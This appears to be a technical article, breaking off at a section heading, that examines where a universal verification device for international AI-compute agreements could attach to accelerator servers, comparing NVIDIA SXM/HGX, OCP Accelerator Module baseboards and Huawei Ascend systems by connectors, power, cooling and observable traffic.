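# Where a single external verification module could attach to AI servers from NVIDIA, AMD, Intel and Huawei

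## What would a universal verification module have to do, and what is inside an AI server?

A verification module is a separate device, added to AI hardware, that produces evidence another party can check about how the hardware is used. Researchers have proposed such devices for international agreements on AI, because a rival has little reason to rely on a promise it cannot confirm, such as a promise to keep training runs below some size or to test a model before releasing it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses two terms from computer security. The prover, which can be a company or a government, operates the hardware and makes claims about its use, and the verifier checks those claims. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests treating the problem as one between the United States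 and China, in which case each country would be both prover and verifier.

Some accelerators, chips built for AI computation such as NVIDIA's GPUs or Huawei's NPUs, can already sign a record of the software that an operator loads onto them. But a verifier who relies on that record has to trust the chip, so a Chinese inspector would be relying on silicon that NVIDIA designed, and an American inspector on silicon from Huawei. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) cites a survey of the available checks on chip design and manufacture, which found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. The attacks covered in the survey include sabotaged doping of the silicon and swapped dies inside a chip package, which nobody can patch after the chips have shipped.

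A small add-on device is a more promising target for inspection than an accelerator because it can be much simpler, and its designers can publish the whole design without giving away trade secrets. Inspection would still be expensive. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) sketch a process in which an international review examines every design choice, overseers watch the factory, and laboratories test and image perhaps one finished device in a thousand. At that rate, the chance of sampling at least one device from a batch of 1,000 doctored ones is 63%, but for a batch of 100 it is only about 10%. Laboratories also need an agreed design to compare the images against, so each additional design requires another review and another production line to watch. A single module that fits every server would avoid this extra work, but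 any flaw in it would affect every server at the same time.

### The flexHEG proposal

Much of the discussion starts from the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes it in a report for ARIA, a British government agency that funds research. A flexHEG has two parts. The guarantee processor is a small computer that collects measurements from an accelerator and checks claims against them. The secure enclosure is a physical barrier around the hardware that reveals or resists tampering.

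*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a developer who claims to have trained a model with fewer than a given number of operations. Each guarantee processor measures the work on its own accelerator. The processors exchange authenticated messages, add up their shares and sign a certificate that the total is below the limit. The verifier receives the certificate without learning the actual total or anything else about the model. The certificate is convincing only if the measurements are real and the signing key stays secret. Each processor also needs a trustworthy clock and enough computing power to redo a sample of the accelerator's work. The paper suggests computing power equal to one of the 192 identical computing blocks on an NVIDIA Blackwell chip as a useful amount.

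The enclosure protects the key and the measurements. The simpler, tamper-evident kind might use seals and cameras like those nuclear inspectors use, so that anyone who opens the hardware leaves a trace. A tamper-responsive enclosure has a mesh of fine conductors running through its wall. Drilling into the mesh changes its electrical properties, and the device immediately erases its keys or destroys the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne found only four devices on sale with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the American certification for such hardware, and think states can probably defeat even today's best enclosures.

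An enclosure can surround one chip, a tray, a rack or the whole building. Larger enclosures are quicker to design because they don't have to fit the shape of a particular accelerator, but operators will want to open them for repairs. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, the run was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and confirmed hardware problems accounted for 78% of the unexpected interruptions.

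Petrie and Aarne list 25 design goals, and a universal module depends above all on the following:

- Standard rack and interconnect compatibility (goal 17). The device should fit common server configurations and work with the links already in them.
- Compatibility with different types of accelerators (goal 24), meaning those that frontier AI developers use.
- Short-notice integration (goal 25), for the case where countries did not manage to work together for years before a treaty.

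Other goals favour a design fitted closely to one accelerator rather than a universal one. The device should have access to the accelerator's workload data, withstand physical attack and barely slow the interconnect. It should also be cheap. The report's rough guess is that a cost increase of 1–2% would be tolerable in ordinary circumstances, 5% where regulation requires it and 20% with high-level political backing.

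There was also a 2027 deadline for being ready for large-scale deployment, which now looks very unlikely to be met. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) puts on-chip metering of computation, including flexHEG, in the third of four readiness classes, which is for mechanisms that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. Petrie and Aarne themselves say their main uncertainty is how easily the mechanism can be integrated on short notice. If integration is straightforward, they expect deployment within two to four years; otherwise, deployment has to wait for accelerator makers to build the mechanism into new products.

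### Retrofit or redesign, evidence or limits

Integrated hardware means a guarantee processor inside the accelerator chip or on its circuit board. It offers the best security and access to data, but it is slow to deploy. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding the changes to all leading designs would take one to four years, and that it would then take 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to replace the old ones in frontier work. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer starts in earnest.

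Retrofitted hardware goes onto existing accelerators, either as an extra part or in place of an old one. It needs less help from the manufacturer, but an attacker can separate it from the accelerator more easily. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, put the number of frontier AI chips worldwide at 20.2 million, so there are many to retrofit. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that if a scheme relied mainly on new chips, older ones would keep running for years with weak guarantees or none.

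A universal module would almost certainly have to be a retrofit, since nobody expects NVIDIA and Huawei to put the same block into their next chips. Opinions differ on how much a retrofit can achieve. Scher and Thiergart judged that engineers could probably design and test one version of flexHEG in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Baker and colleagues also see external devices as perhaps the best way to make insecure chips verifiable, but note that the strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chip. Koopmanschap and Barten consider it an open question whether devices that ignore the differences between chips can cover every case.

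The other distinction is between verification, which supplies evidence of past use, and enforcement, which limits future use. Baker and colleagues separate the two, citing the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks compliance and leaves the response to states. Verification hardware only needs to ensure that tampering leaves a trace, because a prover who wants to stay in a treaty while cheating has to cheat in secret. Ansari argues for this standard. Enforcement has to work against a state that openly leaves the treaty, so the device must be able to disable the accelerator before its owner can disable the device.

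In practice, producing evidence and enforcing limits overlap, because weak evidence can itself trigger a limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require operators to switch off any AI hardware whose use the verifiers cannot establish with enough confidence. But people can switch the hardware off while inspectors watch, so the module doesn't have to. A module that only produces evidence needs no control over the accelerator, which leaves many more places to put it.

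### A server from the inside out

The accelerator is the central component of an AI server, and its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits beside it in the same package. HBM holds the model's weights and the intermediate results of the computation. On an H100, about 3 terabytes pass between memory and processor every second. HBM is the most informative place to monitor, because a copy of its contents would let a verifier test claims about the model's architecture directly. However, an add-on device cannot reach this memory, because the wires connecting it to the processor never leave the package.

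In many servers the package sits on an accelerator module, a small board that plugs into a larger baseboard. The baseboard links several such modules to each other and to the rest of the server. Two streams of data pass through each module's connector. One runs over the scale-up network, the very fast links that join accelerators into a single unit. It consists largely of partial results that the accelerators exchange while they work on the same model. NVIDIA's version of this network, NVLink, carries 900 gigabytes a second on an H100. The other stream runs over PCIe, the general-purpose link to CPUs, network cards and storage, at 128 gigabytes a second. PCIe carries programs and input data in and results out.

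The host board sits beyond the baseboard and holds the CPUs that control the accelerators. The CPUs send each accelerator its kernels, the small programs that it executes. A verifier who could read these kernels would learn a lot about the workload, provided the accelerator executes what it receives. Information that travels through the CPUs and the server's main software is called in-band. The prover runs that software, so a verifier cannot rely on an in-band record unless trusted hardware authenticates it.

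The server also contains a second, much smaller computer, the baseboard management controller (BMC). It monitors and controls the machine independently of the CPUs, usually over its own management network. This out-of-band route carries temperatures, fan speeds, power readings and restart commands, but not model weights. Power draw is hard to fake without physical changes to the hardware, according to Petrie and Aarne, and it can help identify the type of workload, but power readings do not record the computation itself.

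Data leaves the server through a network interface controller (NIC). A current model, NVIDIA's ConnectX-8, handles up to 100 gigabytes a second. Large data centres have two separate networks. The backend or scale-out network joins servers into a cluster and carries the data they exchange during distributed training. The frontend network connects servers to storage and the internet, and carries training data, saved copies of the weights and user traffic. Cables from many servers run to switches in or near the rack. Someone monitoring these switches can see which servers work together and how much data they exchange, but not the traffic that stays inside one scale-up unit.

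Such a unit can be large. NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 fills a rack with 72 accelerators in 18 trays of four, and nine NVLink switches connect them all. A job that fits on 72 accelerators can run without sending its intermediate results over the backend network. The NVL72 also departs from the layout above because each of its boards holds two accelerators and their CPU. There is therefore no connection between baseboard and host board where a module might otherwise be inserted.

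The last connection is the data centre's uplink to the outside world. Cankaya and colleagues describe how an incoming packet passes through a router at the edge of the data centre to a gateway that decrypts it, then crosses the internal network to a server. For a commercial AI service, the packets hold prompts and answers, and each fragment of text streamed back to the user carries about 200 bytes of overhead. A typical link at this edge runs at 100 gigabits a second, about 1/240 of the rate at which data moves between a single H100 and its memory. Monitoring all the traffic here would make it hard to smuggle out the results of a secret workload, but it would not directly stop anyone from running one.

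So data collected farther from the accelerator reveals less, but it is also more uniform across vendors. Every vendor arranges the inside of its accelerators differently, while Ethernet is practically universal on the outgoing cables. Petrie and Aarne prefer data sources that stay the same across accelerators because they need less customization, but the most revealing sources mostly differ from one accelerator to another.

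### Five tests for an attachment point

An attachment point is any place in or around a server where someone could mount the module, power it and give it data. Each candidate has to pass the same tests.

1. Does the module fit? It needs space and a matching connector, and it must not get in the way of the cooling. NVIDIA's B200 accelerator gives off up to 1,200 watts, and some racks pipe liquid directly to the chips, so a board with the right plug can still fail because it blocks a coolant line.

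2. Can it draw enough power? One 192nd of a Blackwell chip corresponds to about 6 watts at the chip's own efficiency. A simple, auditable processor would be less efficient, and it seems safer to plan for tens of watts. Active tamper sensors need a battery as well, for the times when the server is off.

3. What can the module observe there? Memory contents, instructions, network traffic, performance counters (the chip's own tallies of its operations) and power draw support very different claims. A power meter can show that an accelerator was busy on Tuesday night. It cannot show which model was running.

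4. Can the prover route around the module or feed it false data? These are separate failures. A hidden cable that joins two supposedly separate clusters carries traffic past the module, and an interlock, a component through which all data entering or leaving an accelerator must pass, is meant to close such routes. False data is a problem even when the module is properly in place. If it requests a copy of the accelerator's memory over PCIe, the reply passes through several other components, and the prover may have altered one of them.

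5. Is the interface the same across vendors and generations? The plug, the electrical signals and the meaning of the data all have to match. Two servers can accept the same card and report entirely different things to it. And a module that works in every NVIDIA server but in none from Huawei is of little use to a treaty between Washington and Beijing.

Poor fit or too little power adds expense and delay, but an adapter may fix either problem. Failing the fourth test is worse, because a module that signs false data makes the verifier more confident in a false conclusion.

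## How do NVIDIA's SXM and the OCP Accelerator Module differ?

SXM and the OCP Accelerator Module (OAM) are two designs for accelerator modules. A baseboard usually holds eight modules. NVIDIA designs SXM modules for its own chips. OAM is an open specification from the Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry organisation through which companies publish hardware designs for others to build. AMD and Intel both use OAM.

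For designers of a verification module, the main difference is how much of each connector's pinout is public. Anyone can download a list of every pin on an OAM. The specification that NVIDIA gave to OCP covers the pins along the edge of its baseboard but not those under the accelerators.

### What is in the OAM specification

OAM began as an alternative to ordinary PCIe cards, which plug into slots. In *OCP Accelerator Module Design Specification v1.0*, the first full version, from July 2019, Zhao, Jin and colleagues at Facebook, Microsoft and the Chinese company Baidu write that cards lose too much signal between the chip and the slot, and that connecting several of them takes many cables, which make the server less robust and harder to repair.

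A version 1 OCP Accelerator Module measures 102 × 165 mm. The accelerator is on top, and two 688-pin connectors are underneath, 102 mm apart. Four screws hold the module to a metal plate below the baseboard. Everything that enters or leaves the module, except heat, goes through the two connectors.

The pin totals below come from the pin list in the Open Compute Project's *OAI-OAM Base Specification r2.0 v0.75*, a March 2023 draft of version 2.0.

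| Pin group | Pins | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Ground | 634 | Electrical return and shielding |
| Links to other modules | 448 | Seven links of 16 lanes each |
| Host link | 64 | One link of 16 lanes to the CPUs, usually PCIe |
| Power | 116 | 100 pins for the main 48 V supply, the rest for lower voltages |
| Isolation | 26 | Unused pins that separate the 48 V supply from other pins |
| Clocks and management links between modules | 16 | Timing signals and optional vendor-specific links |
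| Control, management, debugging, test and reserve | 72 | Slow signals, mostly one pin each |
| Total | 1,376 | |

A lane is a pair of wires in each direction, so it takes four pins. The seven links to other modules together have seven times as many lanes as the host link. If every lane ran at the connector's maximum of 112 gigabits a second, these seven links would carry about 1.6 terabytes a second each way. A verifier would learn a lot from this scale-up traffic, but a small, simple device would struggle to keep up with it.

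The 72 slow pins include a two-wire bus, through which the BMC reads temperatures and power, and JTAG, a debugging port that can dump the contents of registers and memory. In principle, JTAG is the most revealing part of the connector, because a device outside the chip package has no other direct route to the memory. However, circuits inside the accelerator produce JTAG's replies, so a verifier who uses it has to trust the chip. OCP also wants manufacturers to disable this kind of debugging for remote users and allow it only with physical access or a cryptographic token.

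OCP added security requirements in version 1.1 of its module specification, in July 2020. Current-generation modules must support secure boot, in which permanent code in the chip checks the firmware's signature before running it. OCP only recommends attestation, a signed report of the firmware that is running. Both features still require trusting the chip's maker.

### Power, and what changed between versions

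Version 1 allows a module to draw up to 700 W, a limit set by the connector. The main supply uses 16 pins that can each safely carry 1 A, so the module can draw 16 A. The supply voltage can be anywhere from 44 V to 59.5 V, and at the minimum, 16 A × 44 V = 704 W. The same pins would deliver 864 W at 54 V, but a module's designer cannot assume that every baseboard supplies 54 V. Version 1 also has a low-power option, in which the module runs on 12 V and draws up to 350 W.

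The Open Compute Project's *OCP Accelerator Module (OAM) Design Specification v1.5*, from February 2022, changed much less than version 2.0 did. It kept the previous size and power limits, and its main physical change was a new connector, Mirror Mezz Pro, which needs more force to plug in.

| | Version 1.0 | Version 1.5 | Version 2.0 (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | July 2019 | February 2022 | March 2023 |
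| Board size | 102 × 165 mm | 102 × 165 mm | 102 × 170 mm |
| Distance between connectors | 102 mm | 102 mm | 107 mm |
| Gap between module and baseboard | 5 mm | 5 mm | 5 or 8 mm |
| Pins for the main supply | 16 | 16 | 100 |
| Maximum power | 700 W | 700 W | 1,000 W |
| Modules that run on 12 V alone | Yes | Yes | No |

With 100 supply pins, the version 2.0 connectors can carry 100 A, or 4,400 W at 44 V, which is more than four times the module's rated maximum of 1,000 W. OCP expects a module to draw twice its rated power for up to 20 microseconds at a time, but even this 2,000 W peak needs only about 45 A. The pins therefore no longer limit the module's power, though cooling and the voltage regulators probably do.

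The extra 5 mm between the connectors prevents a version 2.0 module from plugging into a version 1 baseboard, because the two halves of a connector can correct a misalignment of only about 0.76 mm as they come together. A verification module that plugged into OAM sockets would therefore need two versions for OAM alone, not counting any needed for NVIDIA or Huawei.

The Open Compute Project (OCP) released the final text of version 2.0 in September 2023. Its list of specifications had nothing newer as of September 2025.

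### The Universal Base Board

OAM modules plug into a Universal Base Board (UBB), which OCP specifies separately. OCP released version 1.0 of the UBB specification in June 2020, 1.5 in February 2022 and 2.0 together with OAM 2.0. A UBB holds and powers up to eight modules in two rows, with the modules in one row turned 180 degrees relative to those in the other.

OCP allows several patterns for wiring modules together because different neural networks benefit from different patterns, as Meta's *Sharing a common form factor for accelerator modules* explains. In a fully connected board, each module links directly to the other seven, for 28 links in all. If every link uses its full 16 lanes, no lanes are left for connections outside the baseboard, so OCP suggests using only eight lanes per link on the board. In a hybrid cube mesh, each module links directly to only some of the others. One version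 2.0 pattern sends all the links through switches.

These differences affect what a verification module can observe. On a board with switches, traffic between two accelerator modules passes through a shared component that someone could in principle monitor. A fully connected board instead carries this traffic directly between sockets through copper inside the baseboard, with nowhere to plug in a verification module along the way.

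### SXM and the HGX baseboard

NVIDIA introduced SXM with its P100 accelerator in 2016 and has revised it several times. The A100 used SXM4 and the H100 used SXM5. Server makers usually buy a complete baseboard, which NVIDIA calls HGX, with eight modules and their heat sinks already installed. They design the host board, power supply and chassis around it.

In May 2022 NVIDIA gave OCP a specification for the H100 version. *HGX Form Factor Specification* (Norton and Ober, 2022) describes a complete assembly that measures 553 × 416 × 153 mm and weighs about 32 kg. The assembly draws up to 6,860 W at 54 V, which is also within the OAM voltage range. Eight accelerators at 700 W each use 5,600 W of this, leaving 1,260 W for the four NVLink switches and everything else on the board.

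All the connectors listed in the specification are along one edge. They carry a 16-lane PCIe 5.0 link between each accelerator and the host, a narrower PCIe link for the NVLink switches, a few slow management connections, and power. NVLink traffic between the eight accelerators never reaches this edge, so a module mounted there could monitor programs and data coming from the CPUs, but not the partial results that the accelerators exchange.

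Part of the pinout is public. According to the Open Compute Project's *NVIDIA Contributes H100 Tensor Core-based HGX Baseboard Physical Spec to OCP OAI*, NVIDIA's contribution includes drawings and a full list of the baseboard's input and output pins. A server maker can look up which pin resets accelerators 1 to 4, for example. But the connector tables omit the eight sockets under the SXM modules, so they do not show which pins carry power, NVLink or management signals into an accelerator. The specification gives dimensions for the whole assembly, not for a single module.

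This specification is not enough to build a board that fits between an SXM module and its baseboard. The builder would need NVIDIA's help or would have to trace the connections on a real baseboard. A government could probably do the tracing, but a map of the pins would not give the electrical tolerances of links as fast as NVLink, and the work would have to be repeated whenever NVIDIA changed the socket.

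Technicians can remove SXM modules. Norton and Ober list 32 screws for them, four per module. Technicians undo a module's screws when it is faulty and has to go back for repair. The difficulty with SXM is therefore more a lack of documentation than a lack of physical access.

When NVIDIA contributed the HGX specification, OCP announced that it would bring its UBB 2.0 baseboard as close to HGX as possible, with the same dimensions, power delivery, host interfaces and management interfaces. A server maker could then use one chassis for NVIDIA's baseboard and for another company's. If shipping products match in this way, the edge of the baseboard is a more promising place for a standard module than the sockets, since SXM and OAM sockets would still differ. But the announcement came more than a year before UBB 2.0 was finished, so it does not prove that any particular AMD baseboard matches HGX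 pin for pin.

### Why AMD and Intel modules are not interchangeable

AMD and Intel use the same module standard, so a server maker can reuse much of one design for a different set of eight accelerators, but an operator cannot simply replace one of AMD's Instinct modules with an Intel Gaudi. Intel's *Habana Deep Learning Solutions Support OCP OAM Specification*, named for the company behind Gaudi, says that Gaudi2's compliance with OAM 1.1 gives customers "the flexibility to interchange processor equipment". That is reasonable as a description of reusing a server design, but misleading if it is read as a promise that individual modules can be swapped.

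An OCP module may not work in a baseboard designed for another. The Gaudi2's connectors are 102 mm apart, so it will not fit a version 2.0 baseboard. Modules of the same version fit, but their voltages can differ. Some version 1 modules need 12 V and others need 48 V, and Zhao and colleagues advise baseboard designers to detect which kind is present before mixing them. The baseboard can also use two pins to signal a module to reduce its power in three steps. The manufacturer decides how far the power falls at each step, so a server tuned for one accelerator may get an unexpected power reduction from another.

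Both modules can use PCIe for the host link, so the CPUs should be able to detect the new accelerator, but they will need Intel's driver and software to use it. The specification also permits other protocols on the host link's pins, and a module has a separate pin to show whether it supports another protocol.

The links between modules are a bigger problem because AMD's Instinct accelerators exchange data over Infinity Fabric, AMD's own link technology, while Intel's Gaudi uses Ethernet ports built into the chip. OCP left the choice of protocol open on purpose. The UBB team wanted connections that would work with any protocol, according to the Open Compute Project's *Inspur Set to Announce 21 OAM Reference System*. The same copper can therefore carry either type of signal, but an Instinct and a Gaudi cannot communicate over it.

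Replacing all eight modules would remove the protocol mismatch, but the baseboard's wiring must also suit the new accelerators. A chip that needs direct links to all seven neighbours will not work properly on a board that provides only some of them. Gaudi uses some of its ports to connect to other servers, so the board must route those ports out of the server.

A baseboard can identify its wiring pattern through five pins, each either grounded or left open. Only some modules read these pins, and the code changed between versions of the specification. In version 1.5, the setting 00110 means a fully connected board with 16 lanes per link. In the version 2.0 draft, it means a board with seven links between modules plus four that lead off the board. A verification module that read the code without knowing the version could misidentify how the server is wired.

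Cooling is another obstacle. Zhao and colleagues put the limit for air cooling at about 450 W per module in a typical eight-module server, and recommend liquid or other advanced cooling above that. A heat sink or cold plate also has to suit the chip underneath. Many modules have bare silicon on top, which uneven pressure can damage. The pressure on these modules may range from 20 to 60 pounds per square inch, and OCP tells server makers to ask each supplier for its chip's limit. Moving a cold plate from one company's accelerator to another's could therefore leave the chip too hot or crack it.

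OAM only partly standardizes firmware and management. OCP requires a common management bus and standard message formats, and recommends that power readings be accurate to within 2%, which gives a verifier some consistency. But each supplier provides its own tools for updating firmware through the host and for capping power, and decides how a BMC gets some of the error data. *OCP GPU Accelerator Management Interfaces* describes the interfaces of different vendors as having "little commonality" and proposes a shared framework, which suggests that sharing OAM has not made them uniform.

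An OAM from AMD and one from Intel can have the same 1,376 pins in the same positions, so one adapter board could fit both. But to interpret the traffic between accelerators, a verification module would have to decode Infinity Fabric in the AMD server and Ethernet in the Intel server, and it would need AMD's help with Infinity Fabric. Recording encrypted or unexplained bits is easier, but the record is useful only if the verifier has another way to tie it to a workload.

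### The move from modules to racks

The companies that developed OAM have questioned its future. The Open Compute Project's *OCP-SVR-OAI-Open_Accelerator_Infrastructure* (2023) repository includes an August 2024 statement in which the working group reported a noticeable decrease in its activity. The group attributed the decrease to new accelerators needing more power than OAM and UBB had allowed for, companies designing whole racks instead of single baseboards, and big customers wanting their own wiring patterns, possibly with a different design for each customer. It also cited PCIe cards, which were becoming powerful enough to replace OAM for accelerators below 1,000 W.

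The group proposed a survey, a workshop and a new plan. Its members had a strong incentive to defend their own standard, so their assessment is fairly strong evidence that a verification module should not depend on a future OAM 3.0.

Each of the 36 GB200 units in NVIDIA's newer GB200 NVL72 rack combines accelerators with a CPU (SiliconANGLE, 2024), so the rack has no separate SXM modules and no HGX baseboard. *Case Study* (Norton, 2025), a talk about GB200 and its successor GB300, lists new board shapes for the compute trays and a 1,400 A bus bar, the metal conductor that distributes power in the rack.

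Wccftech's *NVIDIA Dives Into Technical Details of Its Blackwell GB200 & GB300 NVL* reports that each tray contains two of these boards, with NVLink connectors at the back and liquid cooling throughout. The front has three sections that customers can fill with their own choice of storage, network cards and management hardware, including the OCP secure control module, a card that carries the BMC and security chips.

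This layout has no SXM sockets for a verification adapter to plug into, but it has two other possible attachment points. Traffic on NVLink, the scale-up network, stays inside the baseboard in an HGX server. Here it leaves the tray through connectors at the back, where a device could at least physically interrupt or copy it. The front sections are already meant for parts that NVIDIA did not design, so a verification card there would not require any change to the accelerator board.

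NVIDIA has still published mostly the physical design of these parts. In October 2024 it announced that it would share the rack architecture, the mechanical design of the trays, the cooling specifications and the dimensions of the NVLink cable cartridges, which hold the cables at the back of the rack. Someone could use this to design a device of the right shape. To copy NVLink traffic, the device would also have to be designed for the electrical signals on the cables, which the announcement does not include.

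NVIDIA's next platform, Vera Rubin, again uses racks in which CPUs and accelerators share boards. NVIDIA is presenting new contributions at OCP's October 2026 summit under the heading of opening this platform. AMD is also moving to complete racks with Helios, designed for its MI400 series. If both companies' largest customers buy racks, the hardware that matters most for an agreement on frontier AI will increasingly come without a removable accelerator module.

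Plug-in modules are still in use. NVIDIA sells its Blackwell accelerators on eight-module HGX baseboards as well as in racks, and AMD's MI300 and MI350 series and Intel's Gaudi 3 use OAM. The installed base is also large. Norton and Ober wrote in 2022 that hundreds of thousands of HGX systems were already in production. That figure came from NVIDIA, in a document that promoted the design, but even a fraction of it would be too many machines to leave out of a treaty. A retrofit for accelerator sockets would therefore need separate designs for SXM and for each incompatible version of OAM, and it would still not cover the newest racks.

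## How are Huawei's Ascend boards and servers built?

Huawei sells its Ascend accelerators, which it calls NPUs (neural processing units), on PCIe cards, in servers with eight accelerators each, and in groups of racks that work as a single machine. The cards fit ordinary PCIe slots, but the servers and racks use Huawei's own modules and links. There doesn't seem to be a public pin list for these modules, as there is for OAM.

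A treaty would have to cover a lot of Ascend hardware. Huawei's Xu Zhijun claims that Ascend has overtaken NVIDIA in Chinese market share, according to 界面新闻's *华为徐直军：昇腾中国市场份额已超英伟达，中国芯片自主化是必然之路* (2026).

"Ascend 910" may mean the original chip or a successor, the 910B or 910C. For example, *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) calls the machine's chip the "Ascend 910", while *StrataCL* (2026) identifies it as the 910C. A verifier who receives an inventory of "Ascend 910" chips would have to ask which ones they are.

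### Cards and eight-accelerator servers

Huawei's *Atlas AI Computing Solution Data* (2021) describes the Atlas 300I, a small inference card that draws at most 67 W, and the Atlas 300T, a training card with an Ascend 910. According to the chip-analysis company TechInsights, Huawei rates the 910 at 310 W and the complete card at 350 W. These cards exchange data with the host over PCIe, so a device designed for a PCIe slot might work with them and with other companies' cards. The newer Atlas 350 is harder to monitor this way because operators can join up to four cards through ports for UnifiedBus, Huawei's own link technology (Huawei, 2025), and traffic on these ports would not cross the PCIe slot.

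For larger jobs, Huawei put eight Ascend 910 modules into a server called the Atlas 800. Model 9000 has four of Huawei's Kunpeng 920 CPUs, and model 9010 has two Intel CPUs instead. Huawei gives these figures for its servers and racks:

| System | Accelerators | CPUs | Power | Cooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas 800 server, model 9000 | 8 Ascend 910 | 4 Kunpeng 920 | 5.6 kW | Air or liquid |
| Atlas 800 server, model 9010 | 8 Ascend 910 | 2 Intel | 5.6 kW | Air |
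| Atlas 650E server | 8 Ascend 950DT | 2 Huawei 950 | About 14.5 kW | Air |
| Atlas 900 PoD, one rack | 64 Ascend 910 | 32 Kunpeng 920 | 43 kW | Liquid |
| Atlas 950 SuperPoD, one cabinet | 64 Ascend 950DT | 16 Huawei 950 | About 100 kW | Liquid and air |

The servers have enough power to spare for a verification module that needs tens of watts. Huawei's *Atlas 800 Training Server* page lists four 3 kW power supplies for model 9010, two of them spares. The other two provide 6 kW, which is 400 W more than the server's maximum draw. Huawei's *Atlas 800 AI Server* page lists six 3 kW supplies for the Atlas 650E, one of them a spare, which leaves about 500 W. Finding a connector that could deliver this power to the module is harder.

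Cooling leaves less freedom in where to place an added board. The liquid-cooled Atlas 800 needs at least 5 litres of coolant a minute, according to Huawei's quick start guide, reproduced in manuals.online's *Huawei Atlas 800 User manual*. From the guide, this flow appears to split into two branches for the NPUs and one for the mainboard, and any added board would have to leave all three clear. The Atlas 650E uses only air cooling, which takes 30 fans and a chassis 619 mm high, compared with about 178 mm for the Atlas 800.

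Some of these servers also connect the CPUs to the accelerators over conventional PCIe. Huawei's *Ascend Product Models* lists the Atlas 800I A2 inference server among the products whose accelerators work in PCIe endpoint mode, in which the CPUs control them as subordinate devices. Huawei's *Atlas 800 Training Server User Guide (Model 9010)* shows that Model 9010 of the Atlas 800 still has standard PCIe slots when all eight NPUs are installed.

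Traffic between the accelerators takes other routes. In the Atlas 650E, each NPU has 784 GB/s of UnifiedBus bandwidth when eight NPUs work together, and 1,680 GB/s when operators join two servers into a group of 16. Both figures equal 112 GB/s for each other NPU in the group (7 × 112 and 15 × 112). Each NPU therefore appears to be linked directly to every other one, which fits Huawei's description of the network as a full mesh. As on a fully connected OCP baseboard, there is no central switch where a verification module could observe all of this traffic.

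### Is the Ascend 910C an OCP Accelerator Module?

Huawei calls the accelerator module in its 910C machines a "HiAM module". According to Huawei's *Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD* manual, each module consists of two Ascend processors joined by a link called SIO, and each node, or server, contains eight modules. Huawei's Atlas 800T A3 and 800I A3 servers also have eight each.

*StrataCL* describes the 910C as a single package with two dies, also joined by SIO. A HiAM module therefore almost certainly holds one 910C, and the manual counts its two dies as separate processors. An inspector comparing software records with the hardware will thus see 768 processors listed for a machine with 384 chips.

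If the 910C were an OAM part, an adapter for OAM sockets might also fit Huawei's servers. EvoKernel Specs' *昇腾 910C*, a community database entry, lists it as one, but cites only a general Huawei product page and community estimates, neither of which establishes the module's shape. Other details in the entry conflict with the paper by Zuo and colleagues, many of whom work at Huawei. The entry lists 64 AI cores and four stacks of memory, while the paper lists 48 cores for matrix operations and eight stacks.

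No public teardown settles the question either. TechInsights (2025) took a 910C apart but released the analysis only to subscribers. Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C* reports where the dies and memory came from, but not which connector the module uses. The name HiAM doesn't rule out OAM, since a company can give a standard module its own name. We still don't know whether the 910C fits an OAM socket, so the designers of a verification module shouldn't assume that it does. Someone with a 910C module could probably find out in minutes by measuring the distance between its connectors and counting the pins.

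### Inside CloudMatrix384

CloudMatrix384, also called the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD, combines 384 Ascend 910C chips and 192 Kunpeng CPUs. Twelve of its 16 racks hold four nodes each, and the other four hold switches. Huawei calls a machine like this a supernode or SuperPoD.

Zuo and colleagues describe a node as having eight NPUs, four CPUs and seven switch chips. All 12 processors connect to the switches over UnifiedBus (UB). UB can carry both programs and partial results, whereas an NVIDIA HGX server sends programs over PCIe and partial results over NVLink. A module that monitored only PCIe could therefore miss programs and data that the CPUs sent over UB.

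The machine has three separate networks:

| Network | What it connects | What it carries |
|---|---|---|
| UB plane | All NPUs and CPUs in the supernode | Partial results, model weights and other data in shared memory |
| RDMA plane | NPUs in different supernodes | Data for training or inference across supernodes |
| VPC plane | Nodes and the rest of the data centre | Storage, management and user traffic |

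Remote direct memory access (RDMA) lets one machine read or write another's memory without going through its CPU. Huawei runs RDMA over Ethernet using the RoCE standard, and only the NPUs connect to this network. Traffic on the virtual private cloud (VPC) network instead leaves the node through Huawei's Qingtian card, which is attached to one of the node's CPUs and combines network ports with a processor that manages the node.

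A module that replaced the Qingtian card could monitor training data coming from storage and answers going to users, but would miss the data that NPUs send directly to another supernode. A module on the RDMA network could monitor that data but would miss the storage and user traffic. Zuo and colleagues expect later versions to merge these two networks, which would reduce the number of exits. For now, a verifier who wants to account for everything that enters or leaves a node has to cover all three exits.

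UB also makes node boundaries less important. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) describes a shared memory space in which any chip can access the memory of any other. An NPU could therefore receive part of a model from any of the 575 other processors in the supernode, not only from the CPUs beside it. Operators also have little reason to keep a job inside one node, because sending data to another node reduces bandwidth by less than 3% and adds less than a microsecond of delay.

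The seven switch chips are the most informative place to monitor a node's UB traffic, since all of it passes through at least one of them. But Huawei made these chips and built them into the node, so a verifier would have to either trust a record the chips produced or find a way to copy the signals entering and leaving them. Copying those signals would mean handling a lot of data, since BestHub's *Inside Huawei’s CloudMatrix384* puts each 910C's UB bandwidth at more than 392 GB/s in each direction, or over 3.1 TB/s for the eight in a node.

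### Which links are optical?

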